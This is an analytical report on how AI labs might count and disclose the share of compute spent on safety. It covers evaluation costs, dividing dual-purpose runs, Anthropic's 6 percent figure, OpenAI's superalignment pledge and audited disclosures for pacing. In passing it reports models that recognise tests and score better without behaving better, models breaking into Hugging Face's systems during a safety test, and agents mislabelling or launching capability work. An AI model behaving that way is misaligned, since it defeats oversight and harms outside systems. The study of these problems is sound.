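Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, often on several snapshots of the model from different stages of training. For some of the weapons tests it used a helpful-only version, because refusals hide a model's capabilities. If a lab trains such a version only for testing, that training is part of the cost of the tests.

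Some of the cost of evaluation is labour, which GPU-hours don't include. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

### Published costs

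Many evaluations now test agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, compiles the costs of several such evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
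| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500, including 1,800 GPU-hours |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a single run of each test is weak evidence. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The independent evaluator METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, including repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating.

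The cost also depends on how long each attempt can run. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how agents' results change with the number of tokens they may use. About 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that one recent model could complete reliably from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours.

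Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used 2.5 million tokens would cost between $20 and $100, and one that used 50 million would cost between $400 and $2,000, before any discount for reused input. A developer pays less to run its own model, but the larger attempt still costs 20 times as much as the smaller one.

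Preparing a test can cost more than running it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks on unknown software flaws in some runs that cost less than $50. To build a harder cyber benchmark responsibly, the testing company EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted it.

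The example lab's $20 million for evaluations would pay for the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, with eight repetitions, about 560 times. But a developer tests many snapshots on many benchmarks. Running ten times as many benchmarks on 20 snapshots would cost about $7 million, and higher token limits could multiply that. Even so, Hugging Face describes evaluation as a rounding error beside training runs that cost $50 million to $100 million, so the example lab probably devotes a larger share of its compute to evaluations than a typical developer does.

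### Four ways to classify an evaluation

The simplest way to classify an evaluation is by its stated purpose. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. The difference affects cost because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a lab needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those the lab tried.

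However, Navaie's distinction does not quite match the division of costs, because a dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do but is run for safety. A lab can record each test's purpose before running it, though its staff could slant that record as easily as they could slant the planning memo for the example run.

Another test is whether the lab would run the evaluation anyway to sell the product. This follows the reasoning behind incremental cost, and labs would clearly run most general benchmarks anyway. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic presented results from prerelease testing as achievements of the product, including a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. But its June 2026 announcement of Fable 5 also included an alignment result, next to feedback from early customers, and using a result in marketing doesn't show that the lab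 would have run the evaluation without a safety reason. The test also has the odd consequence that less safety testing would count as safety work when customers care more about safety, because the lab would do more of it for commercial reasons.

A stricter test is whether the result can stop a release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In other cases, the link between results and releases is weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their stated danger limits. It also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breached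 threshold to a release decision.

Evaluation results more often change the safeguards than stop the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in tests of coding and computer use. Anthropic released it with additional safeguards that those tests did not include. To decide whether an evaluation is a safety cost, a lab should therefore ask whether the result could stop or restrict a release because of risk. Without the words "because of risk", any coding benchmark would count, since a poor score can delay a product for commercial reasons.

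Timing also matters, because a result that arrives after the release decision cannot affect it. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. For an evaluation during training, the equivalent question is whether its result could stop the training.

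The last test is whether the law requires the evaluation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments when they release new frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to evaluating these models for several severe risks.

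Both regimes leave much of the choice of tests to the developer. Anthropic has one compliance framework for both and also engages outside evaluators under it. If a lab names a test in its own framework, the test becomes easier to describe as legally required. That also supports calling it a cost of selling the product, because the lab can't lawfully sell the model without meeting its obligations. Similarly, a crash test that a carmaker must pass is both a safety measure and a cost of selling the car.

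### Three hard cases

The answers below assume that the coding benchmark is part of the lab's assessment of cyber risk, and that the lab would hold back a model if it found a severe jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's safeguards).

| Evaluation | Stated purpose | Run anyway to sell the product? | Could its result stop a release? | Legally required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark that also tests for cyber risk | Both | Yes | Yes, at a high score | Yes, if the lab's framework relies on it |
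| Jailbreak test that customers demand | Safety | Yes | Yes | Probably, in the EU |
| Safety test suite that the lab later trains on | Safety, then training | No | Only before the training | Only before the training |

Coding benchmarks often serve both safety and product work. METR, which prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, mainly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Anthropic tests its models' ability to find software flaws as part of its risk evaluations, and uses the same ability in Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code.

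If both teams need exactly the same run, safety's incremental cost is zero and its stand-alone cost is the whole run, so any split falls within the two limits. Often, though, the teams need different versions. Suppose the product team needs a score with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and the safety team needs one with a limit of 50 million. One long run can supply both, because the log records which tasks the agent had solved by 2.5 million tokens. If every attempt uses its full allowance, then without the safety team the run would use 47.5 million fewer tokens per task, so safety's share must be at least 95 percent.

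The four rules differ most on the jailbreak test. A bank may refuse to buy a model that strangers can easily misuse, so the lab would run the test for commercial reasons. The bank's demand explains why the lab pays for the test, but the test still checks for failures of safeguards. As with the example run, how many hours to count depends on the reader's question. All the hours are safety testing, but only those beyond what customers require go beyond the lab's commercial interest.

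When a lab trains on a test suite, the hours it already spent on evaluation should keep their original classification, since the results were informative at the time. The new hours should count as part of the training run. Training on the suite also makes it less useful as a test, because a high score may now show only that the model has seen the answers. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that scores of 95 percent for every model could mean that companies are training on the benchmark. Hugging Face cites an analysis in which 7 of 17 agent benchmarks had no holdout set, meaning tasks kept private to detect this problem. If the lab must then build a replacement suite, it should charge the cost to the training run that made the replacement necessary. Otherwise a lab could use a safety test to improve its product and report the replacement as more safety work.

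Sometimes the lab reuses the model's answers as well as the questions. Harmful answers recorded by red-teamers can become examples for safety training. If the lab planned both uses from the start, the compute for generating the answers is a joint cost of testing and training.

### Quality-cost accounting

Manufacturers face a similar question about inspection, and quality-cost accounting is the closest established scheme. The American engineer Armand Feigenbaum helped to popularise it in the 1950s. It has four categories, each with a rough equivalent at an AI lab:

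- Prevention costs are for avoiding defects, like compute for safety training and for filtering data.
- Appraisal costs are for finding defects, like evaluations and red-teaming.
- Internal failure costs come from defects that the company finds before a sale, like retraining a model that failed a test.
- External failure costs come from defects that customers or others find afterwards, like responding to an incident.

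The scheme classifies costs regardless of motive. Inspection is an appraisal cost whether a customer, a regulator or the company itself asked for it, so the jailbreak test clearly counts as one. Separate categories would also show when a lab spent heavily on testing but almost nothing on fixing the problems it found.

But quality includes ordinary performance, so all 10 million of the example lab's evaluation hours are appraisal costs under this scheme, and the lab would still have to separate safety from the rest. The scheme also assumes that a company knows what a defect is, as a factory does when it checks a part against a specification. No specification settles whether a model's skill at finding security flaws is a defect.

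Managers use quality costs to judge when more prevention and inspection would cost more than the failures they avoid. This works best when the company bears the cost of failure. An AI developer would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe, so it would spend too little on testing if it counted only its own costs. Testing AI can also harm outsiders, which factory inspection seldom does. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026. In quality-cost terms, spending on appraisal led to an external failure, and preventing another means spending more on isolating the tests.

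### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark's label is poor evidence of what it measures. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. To measure capability, they applied principal component analysis to 26 models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

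Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Two tests of how well models' answers match human preferences, which researchers used to measure alignment, correlated with capability at 79 and 62 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5 percent, so the alignment tests behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements as progress in safety.

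Their models are now more than two years old, and results from 2026 are mixed. Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most capability tests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, had the low refusal rate described above. Tests on which scores can fall as models improve measure something besides general capability. But these comparisons cover only a few models from one company, and Olmo 3 Think's safety score rose during training that had no safety category. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that newer models can also recognise when someone is testing them. A more capable model might therefore get a better safety score without behaving better in use.

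A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability benchmarks can indicate that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability, but it does not show why a lab runs the test. Ren and colleagues arranged scores so that higher meant safer. On that scale, a test of dangerous biology knowledge should correlate negatively with capability, because a model that knows more is more dangerous. Such a test measures capability almost by definition, but a lab may still run it only for safety.

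### The charge at the example lab

Suppose the example lab counts alignment assessments as red-teaming, so that the 6 million hours outside its dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming all went to general benchmarks. Its charge to safety then depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule | GPU-hours charged to safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lab would run every test anyway to sell the product | 0 | $0 |
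| Only tests with a stated safety purpose count | 4 million | $8 million |
| Every test counts, because all results inform the release decision | 10 million | $20 million |

Adding the lab's 5 million hours of safety-only work gives 5, 9 or 15 million hours before any part of the post-training run.

Counting 4 million hours as safety is the most reasonable starting point for a published figure, as long as the lab lists the tests so that outsiders can challenge their labels. To justify counting zero, the lab would have to show that customers alone would have made it run the weapons tests, which is hard to believe for most of those tests. To justify 10 million, it would need evidence that general benchmarks affect decisions about risk. That is possible, since Anthropic's assessment of autonomy risk includes a measure of the model's overall capability over time. But the product team would need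 those benchmarks too. If both teams needed all 6 million hours of benchmarks, the Shapley value would assign half to safety, for a total of 7 million.

All of these figures can omit outside testing. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If the example lab records their requests with its customer traffic, its 100 million GPU-hours don't include that compute, and handing a safety test to an independent evaluator lowers the lab's reported safety compute.

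## How far a reported safety share moves with the method

The example lab can report anything from 5 to 45 percent of the same quarter's compute as safety work, depending on how much of its evaluations and its post-training run it counts as safety. The table combines five ways of counting with three totals: 100 million GPU-hours for all the lab's R&D compute, 85 million when idle time is left out, and 200 million when an assumed 100 million GPU-hours of serving customers are added to the R&D compute.

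| What the lab counts as safety | GPU-hours | Share of 100m | Share of 85m | Share of 200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only jobs | 5m | 5% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Those jobs, the run's incremental cost, and dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming | 12m | 12% | 14.1% | 6% |
| The same, with the Shapley value for the run | 16.5m | 16.5% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Safety-only jobs, the run's stand-alone cost and all evaluations | 27m | 27% | 31.8% | 13.5% |
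| Safety-only jobs, the whole run and all evaluations | 45m | 45% | 52.9% | 22.5% |

The last row exceeds the upper limit on a fair charge, because it assigns safety 30 million hours for a run whose safety training would have taken 12 million by itself. The first row assigns safety none of the run, which is below the lower limit of 3 million hours, though a lab can fairly publish the resulting share as a minimum. That leaves a range of 12 to 27 percent of R&D compute. Of those 15 percentage points, nine come from how the lab divides the run and six from whether it counts general benchmarks.

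If a regulator required a safety share of at least 10 percent, these differences would affect whether the lab complied. If the total were R&D compute, the lab would pass under every method except the one that counts only safety-only jobs. If the total also included compute for serving customers, the 12 and 16.5 percent figures would fall to 6 and 8.3 percent, and the lab would fail under both.

### Which total to divide by

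Leaving out idle time raises every share by about 18 percent of its value. It is the right choice for readers who want to know what the lab did with the compute it used. But the share then rises when more chips sit idle, so a lab that manages its cluster badly can look more committed to safety. Readers who want to know how much of its available capacity the lab gave to safety need the idle hours in the total.

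Whether to include customer service in the total depends on whether readers want to compare safety with other research or with everything the company does. The choice also affects how the safety share changes when a lab increases its safety work. Suppose the example lab gives its safety team another 5 million hours. Safety-only work rises to 5 percent of all compute whether those hours come from customer service or capability research. Its share of R&D compute rises to 9.5 percent if the hours come from customer service and 10 percent if they come from capability research.

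The source of the hours isn't obvious from either share, but it affects the risk. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Readers can tell which source a lab used only if it also publishes the hours for capability research and for customers.

In another example, Dean and Larsen invent a disclosure by a company that uses 4 percent of its compute for R&D that does little to advance capabilities, 64 percent for other R&D, 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse and 21 percent for serving customers. The other 7 percent is idle. The company could truthfully publish the first category as 4 percent of all compute, 4.3 percent of the compute in use or 5.9 percent of R&D compute. It could also add the classifiers and publish 8 percent of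 all compute.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own safety share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much AI R&D Claude performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D from July 13 to July 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

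IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it left out work that advances both capability and safety, as well as separate compute for safety classifiers. The 6 percent is therefore closest to the first row of the example lab's table, where the lab counts only jobs run solely for safety. It is not comparable with a figure that includes part of a mixed post-training run.

The size of the omitted work determines how much higher the figure could go. If m is the percentage of R&D compute that went to mixed work, and none of that work was in the 6 percent, then:

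6% ≤ safety share of R&D compute ≤ 6% + m

If m were 10 percent, the share could range from 6 to 16 percent, depending on the rule for dividing mixed work. The limits would narrow this range, but calculating them requires estimates of what separate runs would have cost. At the example lab, the post-training run alone brings m to 30 percent.

Adding the compute used to serve customers to the total would lower the safety share. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the same proportion held for compute in July 2026, 6 percent of R&D compute would be 3.6 percent of all compute, before adding the classifiers.

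Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, and news accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 and Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean software developers, report it as safety's share of the R&D that AI performs. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. The two earlier accounts are more likely to be right, since they agree and appeared within a day of Anthropic's post. If they are right, AI-driven work took at most about half of R&D compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent estimated for all safety work.

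A safety share measured over one week can differ from the quarterly share because some work uses compute in large blocks. The example lab has about 7.7 million GPU-hours a week. If its post-training run took 6 million hours a week for five weeks, the safety team might get only 150,000 hours in each of those weeks and about 530,000 in each of the other eight. A one-week report would then show a safety-only share of 2 or 7 percent, although the quarterly share would still be 5 percent. Compute use for evaluations can vary even more. If the lab did its 4 million hours of dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming in the two weeks before a release, they would take 26 percent of its compute in those weeks and none in the rest of the quarter.

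In its post, Anthropic describes the figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if AI developers coordinate to slow down. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. That is convincing for total hours, which a scheduler records, but less so for the label on each job. Park says outsiders could verify the split only if the category definitions were published and the classifier that sorts the work were rerun on random samples.

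Even a perfectly verified share would not measure how hard a company works on safety. Anthropic has cautioned, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Researchers who mostly read transcripts and design tests could do valuable work with very few GPU-hours.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise did not specify which work would count or when OpenAI would provide the compute.

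OpenAI's pledge was clearer about the total, since "to date" limits it to compute secured by July 2023. But many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as covering the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which could suggest a total that grows with the company.

The difference is large because OpenAI's compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of its 2023 compute equals 2.5 percent of its total compute three years later. If half of the total goes to R&D, that is 5 percent of R&D compute. Under these assumptions, a company that gave safety the same amount every year would now report a lower share than Anthropic's 6 percent.

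OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work agreed it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. The company reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more between reviews. Kahn's sources said leaders routinely refused this team's requests.

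One of the sources told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute in the last year. Suppose the chips secured by July 2023 provided 100 units of compute a year. Over the four years, safety would receive 80 units at 20 percent a year and 20 units at 5 percent a year. A schedule of 1, 1, 1 and 17 units would also total 20, but safety would have received only 3 units by July 2026.

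The evidence that the team received far less than 20 percent is fairly strong, even though the sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute, though he gave no percentage. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the four years end in July 2027. Providing most of the compute at the end could be consistent with the wording, but OpenAI disbanded the team it had called its main research bet on the problem, which fits poorly with such a plan.

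In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the pledge more broadly, as a commitment to AI safety that had always covered work across the company. The announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts would let OpenAI meet part of the pledge with work it was already doing.

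*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* gives a more specific figure, putting the actual allocation at between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, often on the oldest hardware. It is an unsigned summary that appears to retell a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. It is weaker evidence than Kahn's report because it gives no source or method for the number, but the two accounts are consistent.

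If the detail about hardware is right, the team's share of computing capacity was smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because old chips perform fewer operations per hour. Some experiments on large models also may not fit on old chips at all.

### Facts and rules

Some disagreements about these numbers are about what happened, and records could settle them. Others are about which rule to use for calculating a share.

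| Question | Subject of the dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's team get close to 20 percent? | Fact | Quarterly budgets and chip records |
| Does work on ChatGPT's safety count towards the pledge? | Which work counts | A definition agreed in advance |
| Does the pledge cover compute secured after July 2023? | Denominator | The words "to date", which exclude it |
| Could OpenAI leave most of the compute to the last year? | Period | A published schedule |
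| Did safety-only work take 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute? | Fact, once the categories have definitions | An audit of a random sample of jobs |
| How much of Anthropic's mixed work was for safety? | Allocation key | A choice of rule, since the records can't provide one |

If the 1 to 2 percent figure is accurate and refers to the compute secured by July 2023, the team received less than it would have under either 20 percent or 5 percent every year. Only the reading that puts most of the compute in the last year would fit. Confirming the figure and what it refers to would therefore narrow the disagreement about the rules to whether that reading is credible.

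Similarly, some claims about the example lab hold under any reasonable rule. For example, its safety work took less than a third of its R&D compute for every charge within the limits, whether or not idle time is counted. That claim is less precise than "16.5 percent", but readers don't need to accept the Shapley value to believe it.

### Reporting a range

The most useful figures a lab can publish are the GPU-hours in each category before it divides any of them between safety and capability. The categories are safety-only work, capability-only work, dual-purpose runs, evaluations, customer service and idle time. Readers who reject the lab's rule for dividing the hours can then apply their own. The lab should state the unit, the total, the period and the rule for mixed work beside any percentage it reports.

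It should also report how the percentage changes when it varies one choice at a time. The example lab's 12 percent is a convenient starting point:

| Choice that changes | Alternative | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the post-training run | Stand-alone cost instead of incremental cost | 21% |
| Evaluations | None | 8% |
| Evaluations | All | 18% |
| Total | Without idle time | 14.1% |
| Total | With customer service | 6% |
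| Price of safety-only jobs | Activity-based charges | 13.3% |
| Price of spare hours | Extra electricity only | 10.1% |

At this lab, agreeing on how to treat evaluations and the post-training run would improve the estimate more than a more detailed cost system would. The reverse might be true at a lab that had no large mixed runs but did half its safety work on spare chips, because the price of those chips could matter most. Changing one choice at a time doesn't show the effect of changing several together, so the lab should also report the lowest and highest shares that reasonable combinations produce. The first table gives these shares.

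The 12 and 27 percent figures are answers to different questions, so the range between them is not a confidence interval, and nothing makes its midpoint of 19.5 percent more likely to be the true share. Measurement error needs a separate range. If the lab's estimate of a capability-only run could be wrong by 5 percent either way, its 12 percent figure could be between about 10.7 and 13.4 percent under the same rule. Better measurements would narrow that range but not the one from 12 to 27 percent. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing an estimated error rate and the ratios for converting between types of chip, which would help readers judge measurement error.

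Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capability than too little. A safety share calculated under such a definition is a minimum, and the lab should label it as one.

Comparisons between labs need to apply the same rule to each lab, and even then the ranking may depend on the rule. Suppose a second lab also has 100 million GPU-hours and the same evaluations, but 8 million hours of safety-only work. Its mixed run takes 20 million hours, of which safety added 2 million, and a safety-only run in its place would have taken 8 million.

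| Rule | Example lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only jobs | 5% | 8% |
| Incremental cost, with dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming | 12% | 14% |
| Shapley value, with the same tests | 16.5% | 17% |
| Stand-alone cost, with all evaluations | 27% | 26% |

The second lab's safety share is higher than the example lab's under three rules and lower under the last. If each lab chose its own rule, the example lab could report 27 percent and the second lab 8 percent. IT之家 reports that Anthropic named the lack of a common method and of independent verification as obstacles to comparing labs.

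### Trends under a fixed rule

Changes in a lab's safety share over time can be informative even when readers disagree about its level, because a constant difference between two rules cancels out. Suppose the example lab moves 3 million hours from capability-only to safety-only work in the next quarter and changes nothing else. Its safety share rises by 3 points under all three rules: from 5 to 8 percent if it counts just safety-only jobs, from 12 to 15 percent with the incremental cost of the run, and from 27 to 30 percent with the stand-alone cost and all evaluations.

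Comparisons of safety compute over time should use percentage points or hours rather than growth rates. The same increase of 3 million hours is 60 percent of the lowest starting figure and 11 percent of the highest. A developer that wanted to advertise rapid growth could choose the rule that gives the lowest starting figure.

The difference between rules changes if work moves between categories. If the lab instead moves 3 million hours of safety-only work into its post-training run, safety-only work falls to 2 million hours and the run grows to 33 million. A capability-only run would still take 27 million, so the incremental cost of safety rises from 3 million to 6 million. Its stand-alone cost rises from 12 million to 15 million. The share that counts only safety-only jobs drops from 5 to 2 percent, while the other shares stay at 12, 16.5 and 27 percent. Anthropic's 6 percent excludes mixed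 work, so it could fall for the same reason. A developer that publishes such a figure should therefore publish the size of its mixed category each time.

A safety share can also fall because the rest of the total grew. Between Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, the share of safety prompts fell by more than half, although their number barely changed. Publishing hours or counts beside the shares lets readers see whether safety work shrank or the total grew.

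The definitions and the software that applies them must also stay the same. If a developer sorts its jobs with an AI classifier and later switches to a better one, some of the change in the safety share may come from the switch. The developer can run both classifiers on jobs from the same period and report the difference, or reclassify the earlier records with the new one.

The periods compared must also be long enough, because a change between two one-week snapshots could be mostly due to scheduling. Averaging over whole quarters would reduce this problem, and averaging over complete development cycles would reduce it further for labs that release models irregularly.

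## Counting every dual-purpose run as capability work

A lab can count all 30 million GPU-hours of the example run as capability work, which avoids having to divide them. On November 17, 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a general rule of this kind, which counts compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also serves safety. The rule is one-sided because a safety benefit can never move a job out of the capability category.

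The proposal is part of a debate about pacing, the deliberate delay of AI systems above a given level of capability. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) presented ideas for pacing through domestic regulation. One way to pace development is to cap the share of compute that a company may use for capability R&D. Such a cap gives companies a reason to describe capability work as safety work, and counting every dual-purpose run as capability work removes the easiest way to do that.

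### Verified disclosures

A regulator can enforce a cap only if someone outside the company can check how it uses its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that nearly every pacing plan needs regular reports of compute use that independent auditors can verify. Dean and Larsen turned this into a four-step procedure of logging, classification, publication and audit.

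The company first logs the GPU-hours, chip type and time of every job. For R&D jobs, it also logs the owner, code and data, with links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. When employees or agents use a model internally, the company logs which R&D jobs the model launched. These links help an auditor notice if an agent assigned to safety research has been starting capability experiments.

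The company then converts hours on different chips to a common unit, estimates its idle compute, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen's main examples of capability work are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Lifland explains that experiments count because a rule that delayed only large training runs would let better methods build up unused, and progress could then jump when the runs resumed.

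The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects sampled at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 percent were, the chance would be about 45 percent. An auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled. The sample contains no capability projects, so it cannot reveal safety work that the company has counted as capability.

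Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. According to Lifland, the auditor's job is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see follows the stated allocation and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland considers public release desirable but less necessary than the audit.

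Dean and Larsen show how the company in their invented disclosure might report its compute after moving some of it away from capability R&D:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
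| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company ran the jobs in the second row to serve customers, but the rule counts their hours as capability work because the data helped train a model. With those hours included, the capability total is 66 percent before the change and 20 percent after it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly accelerate AI progress. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

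Capability R&D is so much larger than non-capability R&D that mislabelling a small share of it would greatly inflate the non-capability total. If the company in the first column mislabelled 5 percent of its capability R&D, 3.2 percent of all its compute would move into the non-capability category, whose true size is 4 percent. The same error rate in the other direction would move only 0.2 percent. Dean and Larsen think that their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could still exceed the entire non-capability category.

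### A definition that companies cannot easily evade

In an article published the same day, Westover and Sheffield proposed a definition of "capabilities activities" for laws or voluntary commitments. They set three requirements:

- Restricting the compute used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- The restriction should still work if companies change or redescribe their activities to avoid it.
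- The definition should be fairly simple, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. It also lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore leaves out several kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of these exclusions if they prove too hard to judge.

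Experts could agree that a job is a capabilities activity but disagree about how much it helps capabilities, which Westover and Sheffield do not claim to measure. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they think it matters little how activities that use very little compute are classified. This is a better answer to Thomas's criticism than a claim to have found the true split. The rule is arbitrary as a measure of what the example run was for, but readers know that it is meant to err toward overcounting capability work.

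The think tank IFP would restrict less. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks, and setting thresholds for them. If a developer passed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from those activities to wider use of AI or to safety research. A regulator then wouldn't need to classify a coding experiment that posed no such risk.

### Small benefits and indirect ones

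Dean and Larsen's definitions overlap. They count a job with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capability work, but they define non-capability R&D as work with "minimal" side benefits for capabilities. An interpretability experiment that slightly improves a training method fits both definitions. They say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use non-capability compute to make large capability gains. That is reasonable for a cap, but the boundary matters more for a safety share. If a million of the example lab's 5 million safety-only hours had small capability benefits, counting those hours as capability work would reduce its safety share from 5 to 4 percent.

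The benefits of an experiment may also become clear only after the company has published its figures. A study of why models give false answers might lead to a better training method a year later. The company could revise the old report, but then no safety share would ever be final. It could instead classify each job by the effects a reviewer would reasonably expect at the start, and count doubtful cases as capability work.

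O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove biology text from training data. The filter is safety work by its effects, but a reviewer who followed Dean and Larsen's list would call it capability work. The list includes data filtering, presumably because better data makes better models. This error is acceptable if the reviewer would rather count some safety work as capability work than miss capability work. It would also hardly change the total, because the filter would use so little of a large developer's compute.

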